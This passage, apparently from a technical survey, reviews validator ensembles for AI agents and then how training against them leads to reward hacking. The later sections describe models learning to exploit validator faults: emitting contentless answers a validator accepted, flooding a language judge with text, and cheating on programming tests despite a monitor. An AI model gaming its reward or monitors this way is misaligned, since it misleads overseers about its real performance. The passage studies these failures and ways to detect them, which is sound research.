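FacTool's lead was largest for citations, because a model can't determine from memory whether an obscure paper exists. FacTool accepted none of the 153 wrong citations, while GPT-4 alone accepted more than 60% of them. FacTool also rejected 3 of the 33 correct citations.

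A tool doesn't help much if the model misreads its output. When FacTool used ChatGPT instead of the stronger GPT-4, it judged 74.3% of claims in factual answers correctly, slightly fewer than the 75.5% ChatGPT judged correctly without searching. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie comes from the United States, citing a passage about its invention in San Francisco.

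The mathematics results show that giving each claim only one kind of check can miss errors. FacTool judged 98% of the calculations correctly but accepted 20 of the 53 wrong solutions. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price. The solution multiplied the number of glasses by the full price, and FacTool passed it because the multiplication was right. A language validator that compared the calculation with the question might have caught this mistake. Chern and colleagues did not test such a combination, so their experiment shows that a suitable tool can beat a language model alone, but not that combining several kinds of validator beats using the best one.

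### VerifiAgent: a language check and then a tool

*VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) came closer to that test. Its validator first makes a language check. It lists the known facts and the goal of the question, rewrites the solution as separate steps, and judges whether the solution is complete and its steps follow from each other. It then solves the question with a tool and compares the results. It can choose a Python interpreter, a search engine or a symbolic solver (a program that derives conclusions from logical statements). Finally, it returns a verdict with a confidence score and, if it rejects the solution, an explanation of the error.

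With GPT-4o as both agent and validator, VerifiAgent was more accurate on all seven sets of questions than three methods that used GPT-4o as a language validator. It beat the best of the three by 1 to 5 percentage points. The lead was largest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that depend on general knowledge, and smallest on school mathematics and one of the two logic sets.

Han and colleagues also removed each layer in turn on three datasets, which compares a mixed ensemble with each of its two members alone. The StrategyQA row is a rare measurement of language and retrieval checks combined. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

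| Questions | Tool | Both layers | Tool only | Language check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Python | 85 | 79 | 75 |
| ProverQA (logic) | Symbolic solver | 77 | 74 | 74 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Search engine | 84 | 83 | 78 |

The combination beat its best member by 6 points when the tool was Python, 3 when it was a solver and 1 when it was a search engine. Search accounted for most of the performance on StrategyQA, and a one-point lead could easily be chance. The language check alone was no better than asking GPT-4o whether the solution was correct, which scored 75%, 75% and 78%. The combination also uses more computation than either layer alone, which may explain part of its lead.

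On MATH, adding the language check to the tool mainly reduced false acceptances. The reported precision and recall, together with the agent's 69.4% accuracy, imply the following approximate error rates:

| Version | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 34% | 8% |
| Tool only | 61% | 4% |
| Language check only | 74% | 2% |

If a solution had to pass both layers and their errors were independent, the false acceptance rate would be about 45%. The lower observed rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the errors are negatively correlated, because the language check also rewrites the solution into clear steps, which may make it easier for the tool to check. Han and colleagues state that the language check mainly improves recall, meaning that it reduces false rejections. That was true on ProverQA, but on MATH the language check doubled the false rejection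 rate.

VerifiAgent nearly always used the same tool for a given type of question. It used only the search engine on StrategyQA and only the solver on ProverQA, and Python made up 98.6% of its tool use on MATH. Even on ReWild, which mixes question types, Python made up 84.5%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether a search can catch errors that a calculation misses on the same question.

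Choosing one tool per claim lets a system check a wider range of claims, but each claim still depends on one tool. Suppose the heating program's report states that the boiler uses 16 m³ of gas an hour at full power. A system that chooses one tool might look this up in the manual. If it finds the manual for a similar boiler that uses the same amount, it accepts the claim, even if the figure is wrong for this boiler. A system that uses several tools would also calculate the gas use from the boiler's output and efficiency, or read the meter during a test, and either check could expose the mistake. The newer system by Sun and colleagues also requires several checks for one claim, but it combines execution with language.

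In another VerifiAgent experiment, an agent kept producing solutions until VerifiAgent accepted one. This helped much less when the model running VerifiAgent was much weaker than the agent, even though VerifiAgent had access to Python. With GPT-4o as the agent on MATH, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 74.0% with an average of 1.5 attempts per question, while taking the most common of ten answers gave 73.5%. When the stronger o3-mini was the agent and GPT-4o still ran VerifiAgent, accuracy rose only from 87.9% to 88.3%, while taking the most common answer gave 91.1%. Running VerifiAgent on o1-mini instead raised accuracy to 91.4%.

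### Simulating control actions before carrying them out

A simulator is most useful when a wrong action could do damage. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a design for industrial plants. When a reading leaves its permitted range, a language model proposes an action. A digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, runs the action, and a validator compares the result with the plant's limits. If the action breaks a limit, another language model turns the validator's report into new instructions and the cycle repeats. After a set number of failures, a cautious fallback program or a person takes control.

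The first experiment used an abstract plant, represented as a map of states with permitted moves between them. The agent had to find a route from a fault to normal operation. A simulator followed the proposed route and reported any forbidden move, and the agent could revise its route up to five times. Vyas and Mercangöz generated 20 maps in each of ten sizes. Averaged over the sizes, the results were:

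| Agent's model | Valid route at first attempt (%) | Valid route after feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 53 | 61 |

Feedback helped the two stronger models much more than the Llama model, which often proposed a route again after being told to avoid it. Its difficulty using the verdict limited how much the feedback helped. The task was also ideal for a simulator, because the map contained all the rules and the check could not be wrong. An ordinary search algorithm would solve the task without a language model.

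The second experiment used two small laboratory heaters, one cooled by a fan. The agent set the power of each heater to keep their average temperature at a target. One check tested whether a proposed setting would bring the average closer to the target, and another tested whether the power was within limits. Vyas and Mercangöz ran the system on the real heaters and on a digital twin. They compared it with PID control, the standard method in industry, which uses a fixed formula to adjust power based on the temperature error.

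| Setting | Average error, PID | Average error, GPT-3.5 with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real heaters | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Digital twin | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The language model's error was 35% higher than PID's on the real heaters and about three times as high on the twin, although the abstract describes the performance as "similar". GPT-4o did worse than GPT-3.5 on the twin, with an error of 0.82. The abstract also states that the feedback loop is critical, but the paper reports no results from a run without it.

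This experiment was also a weak test of simulation as a validator, because the digital twin replaced the heaters rather than previewing the agent's actions. According to the printed instructions, the language model itself predicted the temperatures 30 seconds ahead, and its predictions could be badly wrong. In one example, it predicted a rise of 3.7 degrees between the third and the thirtieth second, while the physical equations gave 0.5. A real simulator in its place would probably have given much better verdicts.

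The test on real heaters did reveal a problem that had not appeared in the twin, where the simulated plant paused while the model ran. Each setting was meant to last 30 seconds, but choosing and checking one took 34 seconds on average. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the temperatures had changed by the time the system approved a setting. A check on a physical system has to finish before its starting data are out of date, or predict the state in which the action will begin.

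### AIVV: an alarm and three language models

*AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer comparison, but its simulator only generates the test data. The system monitors an underwater vehicle's heading and tries to distinguish real faults from noise and sharp turns. It combines a mathematical check with language models, an approach that a validator for AI agents could copy, although the system doesn't validate an agent's output itself.

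A small neural network predicts the vehicle's next heading, and the system raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the measurement by more than a bound C, set so that about 95% of normal readings stay within it. Three language models then vote on whether there is a real fault. One compares the readings with the vehicle's requirements, another assesses how the vehicle would behave after a failure, and the third considers the vehicle's technical design. If at least two judge the alarm false, the system adjusts a copy of the neural network or its bound and tests the reading again. If the reading now passes, the copy replaces the original. Otherwise, the three models vote again, and their second decision is final.

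Kwon and colleagues ran 75 simulations of each of three missions and counted the runs in which the system correctly identified the fault scenario:

| Version | Hovering (%) | Mapping a grid (%) | Complex mission (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 45.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm and language models | 98.7 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Alarm, language models and adjustment | 100 | 89.3 | 93.3 |

The gains are large, but the baseline is weak. The alarm was right on 99.4% of individual readings in the mapping mission and still scored 0%, so a few false alarms seem to be enough to fail a run. An alarm that can't distinguish a turn from a fault will almost always fail on this measure. A fairer baseline would add a simple rule, such as ignoring alarms while the vehicle is turning. Kwon and colleagues also did not test the language models without the alarm, so the results don't show whether the combination outperforms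 its best component.

The three votes are not independent either. The third model is instructed to use the second model's findings as its main signal, so an error by the second model can decide the vote. Performance also depended heavily on which model filled which role. When Kwon and colleagues assigned the same five models to different roles, the success rate fell from 100% to between 44% and 93%, partly because some models returned badly formatted answers. The published arrangement is the best of five, so its results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new missions. The system was not tested on a real vehicle.

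### When a source and a simulation disagree

In the earlier simulation example, a boiler output of 150 kW at −9 °C outside heated the rooms to 21 °C if the building lost 5 kW per degree, but only to 18 °C if it lost 5.5 kW. Suppose the agent reports that this output will keep the offices at 20 °C. A retrieval validator finds an energy survey with the lower heat loss, which supports the claim, while a simulation using the higher heat loss contradicts the claim. Adding a language validator and taking a majority vote would be a poor way to settle this, because that validator has no information about the building that the other two lack.

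Apparent conflicts in the evidence are worth checking first, since they may not be real. Chern and colleagues describe a claim that Jupiter's density is 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre. One source gave 1.33 and another 1.326, and the language model treated this rounding difference as a contradiction. In the heating example, the survey and the simulation might cover different conditions, for instance if the survey describes the building with its blinds closed or the simulation includes open doors.

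The type of claim also determines how much weight each validator deserves. A manual is the better authority on what the manufacturer permits. If it limits the water to 75 °C, a simulation in which the boiler runs safely at 78 °C does not refute that limit, because the simulation may omit the damage the limit prevents. A simulation of the building is often the better guide to how its rooms will warm up, since the manual has no information about the walls. This only holds if the simulation is accurate, and *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) names dependence on precise digital models as a limitation of such systems.

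If the conflict is real, the next step is to find the input that causes it. The rooms must be 29 degrees warmer than the outside air, so the claim is true only if the building loses less than 150 / 29 = 5.17 kW per degree. A person or a sensor can measure this heat loss to resolve the disagreement between the two validators. If the boiler needs 121 kW to hold the rooms at 20 °C on a night when it is −2 °C outside, the heat loss is 121 / 22 = 5.5 kW per degree. This is above 5.17, so the simulation was right and the survey is out of date or wrong.

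When no measurement is available, the ensemble can use the validators' past error rates. Suppose that for claims about room temperature, retrieval accepts 90% of correct claims and 60% of wrong ones, because surveys often describe a building as it was designed. The simulation rejects 15% of correct claims and 75% of wrong ones. If the odds that a claim is correct were 1.5 before the checks, and retrieval accepts it but the simulation rejects it, the odds become 1.5 × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.15 / 0.75) = 0.45, or a probability of 31%. This assumes that the validators' errors are independent. If the simulation took its heat loss from the same survey that retrieval used, the two could share a mistake, and their agreement on other claims would also be weaker evidence.

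If an action is hard to undo, the system should wait until somebody resolves the conflict. For a heating program, a reversible trial is usually better, such as running it for one cold day with the old controller ready to take over.

AIVV resolves conflicts more automatically, through an adjustment step. When the language models overrule the alarm, the system adjusts a copy of the alarm and keeps the copy if the disputed reading now passes. It doesn't check whether the copy still detects known faults, so if the language models wrongly dismiss a real fault, the adjustment can make the alarm less sensitive to the next one. A developer who changed a building simulation until it agreed with the survey would create the same problem. Testing the adjusted version on a fixed set of known faults before adopting it would reduce this risk.

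### All four kinds together

None of these systems combines all four kinds of validator and measures the effect of removing each one. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) comes closest, with a planning system for industrial maintenance. A program first checks that the agent's plan has the right format and that each step depends only on earlier ones. A language model then uses retrieved records of similar past runs to predict what the plan's first steps would produce. Another language model, the critic, decides whether the predicted output is enough to answer the user. If it is, the system skips the remaining steps.

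SPIN contains elements of all four kinds of check, but its retrieval and simulation differ from those described earlier. It retrieves past runs to improve a prediction, rather than sources to test a claim, and its "simulator" is a language model making a guess rather than a model with explicit rules. SPIN's main purpose is to avoid unnecessary work.

Ozaki and Patel tested SPIN on 261 maintenance requests and removed the simulator or weakened the critic on about 140 of them:

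| Version | Requests | Steps per request | Steps accomplished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 261 | 4.07 | 63.8 |
| SPIN | 261 | 2.39 | 70.6 |
| SPIN without the simulator | 139 | 2.53 | 66.5 |
| SPIN with a weaker critic | 141 | 2.87 | 61.9 |

SPIN clearly saves steps, but its effect on quality is less certain. The last column counts steps, not solved requests, and the percentage can rise just because the system skips later steps that would have failed. The two reduced versions also ran on different, smaller sets of requests. On the 95 requests shared by all versions, SPIN repeated fewer steps than the original agent, and removing the simulator undid much of this improvement. Failures to verify results did not clearly decrease. Ozaki and Patel suggest that SPIN may remove checking steps because they look redundant.

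Retrieval and simulation can also work in sequence, with sources supplying the conditions that a simulated test must meet. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) generate test cases for business agents from a structured collection of regulations. They describe how simulated cases exposed a fault in a bank's agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent had missed two matches because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. In their main experiment, the generated cases covered 48.3% of the relevant regulations, compared with 33.1% for cases built around invented customer types. The advantage over simply asking a language model for test cases was not statistically reliable. The experiment measured test coverage and did not assess how accurately a validator judged the agents.

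Existing studies establish little about retrieval in a mixed ensemble beyond VerifiAgent's one-point lead over its search layer alone. There is good evidence that feedback from an exact simulator improves plans, but no study compares a simulator alone, another validator alone and the two together on the same actions.

An experiment with all four kinds of validator could reuse the verdicts recorded to measure error correlation, on tasks like the heating program where every kind applies. Removing one validator at a time would show what it adds to the other three, but this can understate its value when another validator catches the same errors. If a search and a simulation both detect a wrong boiler limit, removing either changes nothing, but removing both would let the error through. Researchers should therefore compare all 15 combinations of the four. If the validators work separately, this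 needs no additional runs, because researchers can combine the recorded verdicts in different ways.

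## What happens when agents are optimised against an ensemble

Recorded verdicts show how well an ensemble judges outputs that agents have already produced, but they are a much weaker guide to how well it will judge an agent trained to pass it. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including wrong outputs that the ensemble accepts. These gradually replace the wrong outputs that it rejects, so its false acceptance rate can rise even if the ensemble stays the same. Best-of-N selection has a similar effect without changing the agent, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a wrong output with a very high score. Researchers call both problems over-optimisation or reward hacking, and neither requires the agent to intend to deceive.

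### How training changes the error rates

Suppose an ensemble accepts 20% of wrong heating programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. Two in every 100 wrong programs share a flaw that the ensemble never detects, and it accepts about 18% of the others. If training rewards the agent for each accepted program, a program with this flaw always earns the reward, while a correct program earns it only 90% of the time. Training can therefore make the flaw more common. If 80% of wrong programs eventually have it, the false acceptance rate will be about 84%, although a test on the original programs would still give 20%.

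In the formal model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the average reward is the share of outputs that the validator accepts, both correct and wrong. This reward can rise while the share of accepted correct outputs shrinks, as long as the share of accepted wrong outputs grows faster. The paper uses "reward hacking" only for this case, and not for every increase in the wrong share, which can occur while the model is still improving.

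In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) planted faults in simple validators and ran a search that repeatedly favoured the answers they rewarded. On arithmetic problems, the final answers earned an average reward of 0.97, but a stricter validator accepted only 15% of them. Because the faults were deliberate and the tasks tiny, the experiment shows that optimisation can exploit validator faults, but not how often this happens in practice.

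### The signal that remains after errors

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of validator errors in training. They measure how much a validator can teach by the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

A perfect validator has a J of 1, and a validator that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong outputs receive more reward on average than correct ones.

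A common training method rewards each attempt by how far it exceeds the average for the same task. Suppose half of the attempts are correct, and the validator again accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of correct ones. The average reward is 0.55, so correct attempts score 0.35 above it on average and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect validator, both distances would be 0.5. The validator's errors therefore reduce the signal to 70% of its full size, which is the value of J. Some training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which rescales the signal again.

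With the error rates from the combination example and independent errors, J is 0.70 for one validator, 0.77 when both of two must pass an output, 0.63 when either may pass it, and 0.87 for a majority of three. With an error correlation of 0.4, J falls from 0.77 to 0.74 when both must pass.

Requiring both validators to pass an output doesn't always give the stronger signal. If t and f are again the rates at which each validator accepts correct and wrong outputs, requiring both to pass multiplies J by t + f, while accepting a pass from either multiplies it by 2 − t − f. Suppose two strict validators each accept 70% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. J is 0.65 for each alone, 0.49 if both must pass and 0.81 if a pass from either is enough. Many validation programs in VerifierBench were strict in this way, so accepting a pass from either would be the better rule for them, judged by J alone.

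*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that the sign of J determines whether training makes correct outputs more or less common. Gupta and Joshi report that its experiments on programming agree, but that the results also depend on which type of error is more common. At a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. They also describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which lowers J to 0.2. One model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

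J is a reliable guide only if all wrong outputs are equally likely to pass and all correct outputs are equally likely to fail. In the heating example, J starts at 0.70, even though programs with the hidden flaw already earn more reward than correct ones. J becomes negative once about 88% of wrong programs have the flaw.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of such consistent errors by planting them in a validator for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a correct validator solved 85.6% of the tasks. The share fell to 0.6% with one planted error and stalled at 64.3% with another. An error that gave undeserved reward only half the time did no such damage, because the model gained too little from it.

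Some consistent errors are also fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) trained models on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out tests, and the wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 training steps. The weak tests still distinguished right programs from wrong ones on average, and the models apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

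### A program and a language model in mathematics training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on training with a mixed ensemble. Its ensemble combined a program that checks a final answer against the known solution and a language model that judges whether the two are equivalent. The program is closest to an execution validator, although it only compares answers and doesn't run the work. The trained model solved mathematics problems and was not an agent, but an ensemble used to train agents could fail in the same way.

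On most of the test sets, more than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average because they failed to recognise some equivalent forms of an answer. On general science questions, the programs accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated solutions.

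In the ensemble, the language model checks an answer only if the program rejects it, so an answer passes if either accepts it. Huang and colleagues used the ensemble as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR, a set of mathematics problems. The first two columns of figures give the ensemble's performance before training, and the last gives the trained model's best average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

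| Reward | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct | Best accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 93.5 | 99.5 | 55.0 |
| Program or general language model | 96.8 | 98.6 | 57.3 |
| Program or the team's own trained validator | 97.3 | 98.3 | 55.6 |
| Program or general-verifier, another trained validator | 98.7 | 99.4 | 57.0 |

The general language model and the team's own validator looked almost equally good before training, but training against them produced very different results. With the team's validator, the reward jumped after about 450 training steps, while independent checks of sampled answers by GPT-4o showed that true accuracy was falling. The model being trained had learned to give answers with no mathematical content, which the validator accepted. The table understates the damage because it uses the best version from each run, saved before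 accuracy collapsed.

On two other sets of problems, training with the ensemble that included the team's validator gave lower accuracy than training with the program alone. Accuracy was 55.5% instead of 58.7% after training on harder mathematics problems, and 35.9% instead of 41.4% after training on science questions. The 35.9% was slightly below the model's accuracy before training. With general-verifier as the other member, the ensemble beat the program alone by 1.9 points on the mathematics set and 3.6 points on the science set. Training with a mixed ensemble can therefore give better or worse results than training with one of its members, depending on the other member. Huang and colleagues did not train with the language validators alone, so the comparison with the best single member is incomplete.

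Huang and colleagues also gave the validators 13 types of meaningless or misleading answers. On most of the main types, their trained validator was easier to fool than the model they had built it from. xVerify, which returns a verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of any main type. In a training run with the larger version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. This is encouraging, but one stable run doesn't prove that a validator is safe. The general language model accepted more than 20% of several types of bad answer, yet the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to discover how.

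### Why the combination rule matters

If an output passes whenever any one validator accepts it, a single weak validator can let a wrong output earn a reward. In the mathematics experiment, the program accepted almost no wrong answers, but this offered no protection because it couldn't overrule the language model. Each added validator can also introduce new errors that training could amplify. A possible compromise is to overturn the program's rejection only when two different validators accept the output, although Huang and colleagues did not test this.

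If every validator must pass an output, a wrong output earns a reward only when all of them err on it. This makes exploitation harder, but it is still possible when the validators have different weaknesses, because one output can contain a flaw that the first validator misses and another that the second misses. Training is less likely to find such a combination, because an output that fools only one validator earns nothing. If the ensemble averages scores instead, fooling one validator raises the reward, and further training can build on that exploit.

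The protection also depends on whether the validators check the same requirement. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training an agent with the mixed validator from *ARE*, in which a program checks exact details and a language model checks free text. On search tasks, the agent learned to write text that overwhelmed the language model, which then accepted wrong results. The program didn't check the text, so it couldn't prevent this. Adding a general check of the text's style stopped the exploit. The original validator had only one check for each requirement, so it was no harder to exploit than its weakest check, even though every check had to pass.

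Stricter rules also make undeserved rewards relatively more attractive during training, because each false rejection removes a reward that the agent earned honestly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports a related effect on programming tasks where a model could cheat on the tests. Without any safeguard, every training run ended in cheating when the problems were hard, but only 60% did when more of the problems were easy enough for the model to solve.

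Wong and colleagues also combined the tests with a language model judge that penalised suspected cheating, but the model in training still learned to cheat in most runs. For comparison, they simulated a judge that made random errors. Even at 70% accuracy, the simulated judge prevented cheating at least as well as the real one, whose accuracy before training was no lower. A model can learn to exploit consistent errors but not random ones, so a judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would prevent cheating.

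Mixed rewards can still help, as they did in Agent World Model, but that experiment doesn't show whether the combined reward would have kept its advantage with longer training.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers first studied this problem with same-kind panels of reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

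combined score = mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one reward model gives a bad answer 10 points and the other four give it 2, while all five give a good answer 3. The bad answer has the higher average, 3.6 to 3, but the good answer has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. The minimum fails only if all five models overrate the bad answer.

A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the penalised average showed no over-optimisation. The plain average showed it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised average reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which also made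 the trained model worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. When they used best-of-N selection to choose summaries, an evaluator preferred the result to the original model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training, and 90% with five trained separately from the start. Diversity helped, but in reinforcement learning all the members rewarded some of the same superficial features, which did not improve the outputs. The share of assistant answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length.

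Later work with language models found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model according to the verdicts of several evaluator models. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive how shared errors affect best-of-N selection. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's average error. If the errors have no extreme outliers, the chosen output's score exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

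√(2v ln N),

apart from any constant error that affects every candidate equally. If all the validators have the same error variance, v is that variance divided by the effective number of votes. For one validator with a variance of 1 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.6. For five with independent errors it is 1.2, but with an error correlation of 0.4 it is 1.9. Even an unlimited number of validators with that correlation would only reduce it to 1.7.

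They also prove that the validators' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every validator overrates an output by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if the output were better. Penalising disagreement doesn't correct this, because the shared error doesn't make the validators disagree more. Detecting the error requires outside information, such as a known answer.

In one test, a very weak model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. Five learned judges together selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At least one candidate was correct for about 37% of the problems, so the panel failed to select a correct answer for most of the problems where one was available.

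### Held-out validators and fresh human checks

Developers can detect over-optimisation by withholding a validator from training and using it only to check the results. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of validators for robots, recommends giving outputs that passed the training validator to a separate panel and measuring what share the panel rejects. Developers would have to repeat the test as training continues, because a correction made after one round may not hold after the next.

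*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this approach to compare two language validators that checked answers against lists of criteria. Training against the weaker one raised the reward sharply, but the answers improved much less by the held-out panel's judgement. Gupta and Joshi report that the panel rejected a growing share of the medical criteria that this validator newly marked as met, rising from 39% to 65% during training. The stronger validator reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

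A held-out validator is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training validator. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other language models not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise saw more over-optimisation with an evaluator that was not trained on the same preference data. For an agent trained on tests and a language model's verdicts, a held-out simulation or state check would probably be more informative than another language model. New tests can also help if they cover cases the training tests did not.

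People can measure the new error rates directly by checking outputs from the trained agent rather than the original test set. Suppose the ensemble that requires both validators to pass accepted 50% of heating programs before training and accepts 90% of 1,000 new ones. Engineers check 200 of the 900 accepted programs and find 40 wrong, which implies about 180 wrong programs among the 900. They also check 50 of the 100 rejected programs and find 40 wrong, which implies about 80 among the 100. The false acceptance rate is then 180 / 260, or 69%, and the false rejection rate is 20 / 740, or 3%. J has fallen from 0.77 to 0.28. The share of correct programs has risen from 60% to 74%, a much smaller increase than that in the acceptance rate.

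Such checks detect the problem better than they fix it. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiment with planted errors, replacing the faulty validator with a perfect one on every tenth training step let a stalled model keep improving, but slowly. Preventing a collapse required the perfect validator on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the outputs that the faulty validator rewarded. People could rarely check outputs that often, so developers would usually have to stop training and repair the validator.
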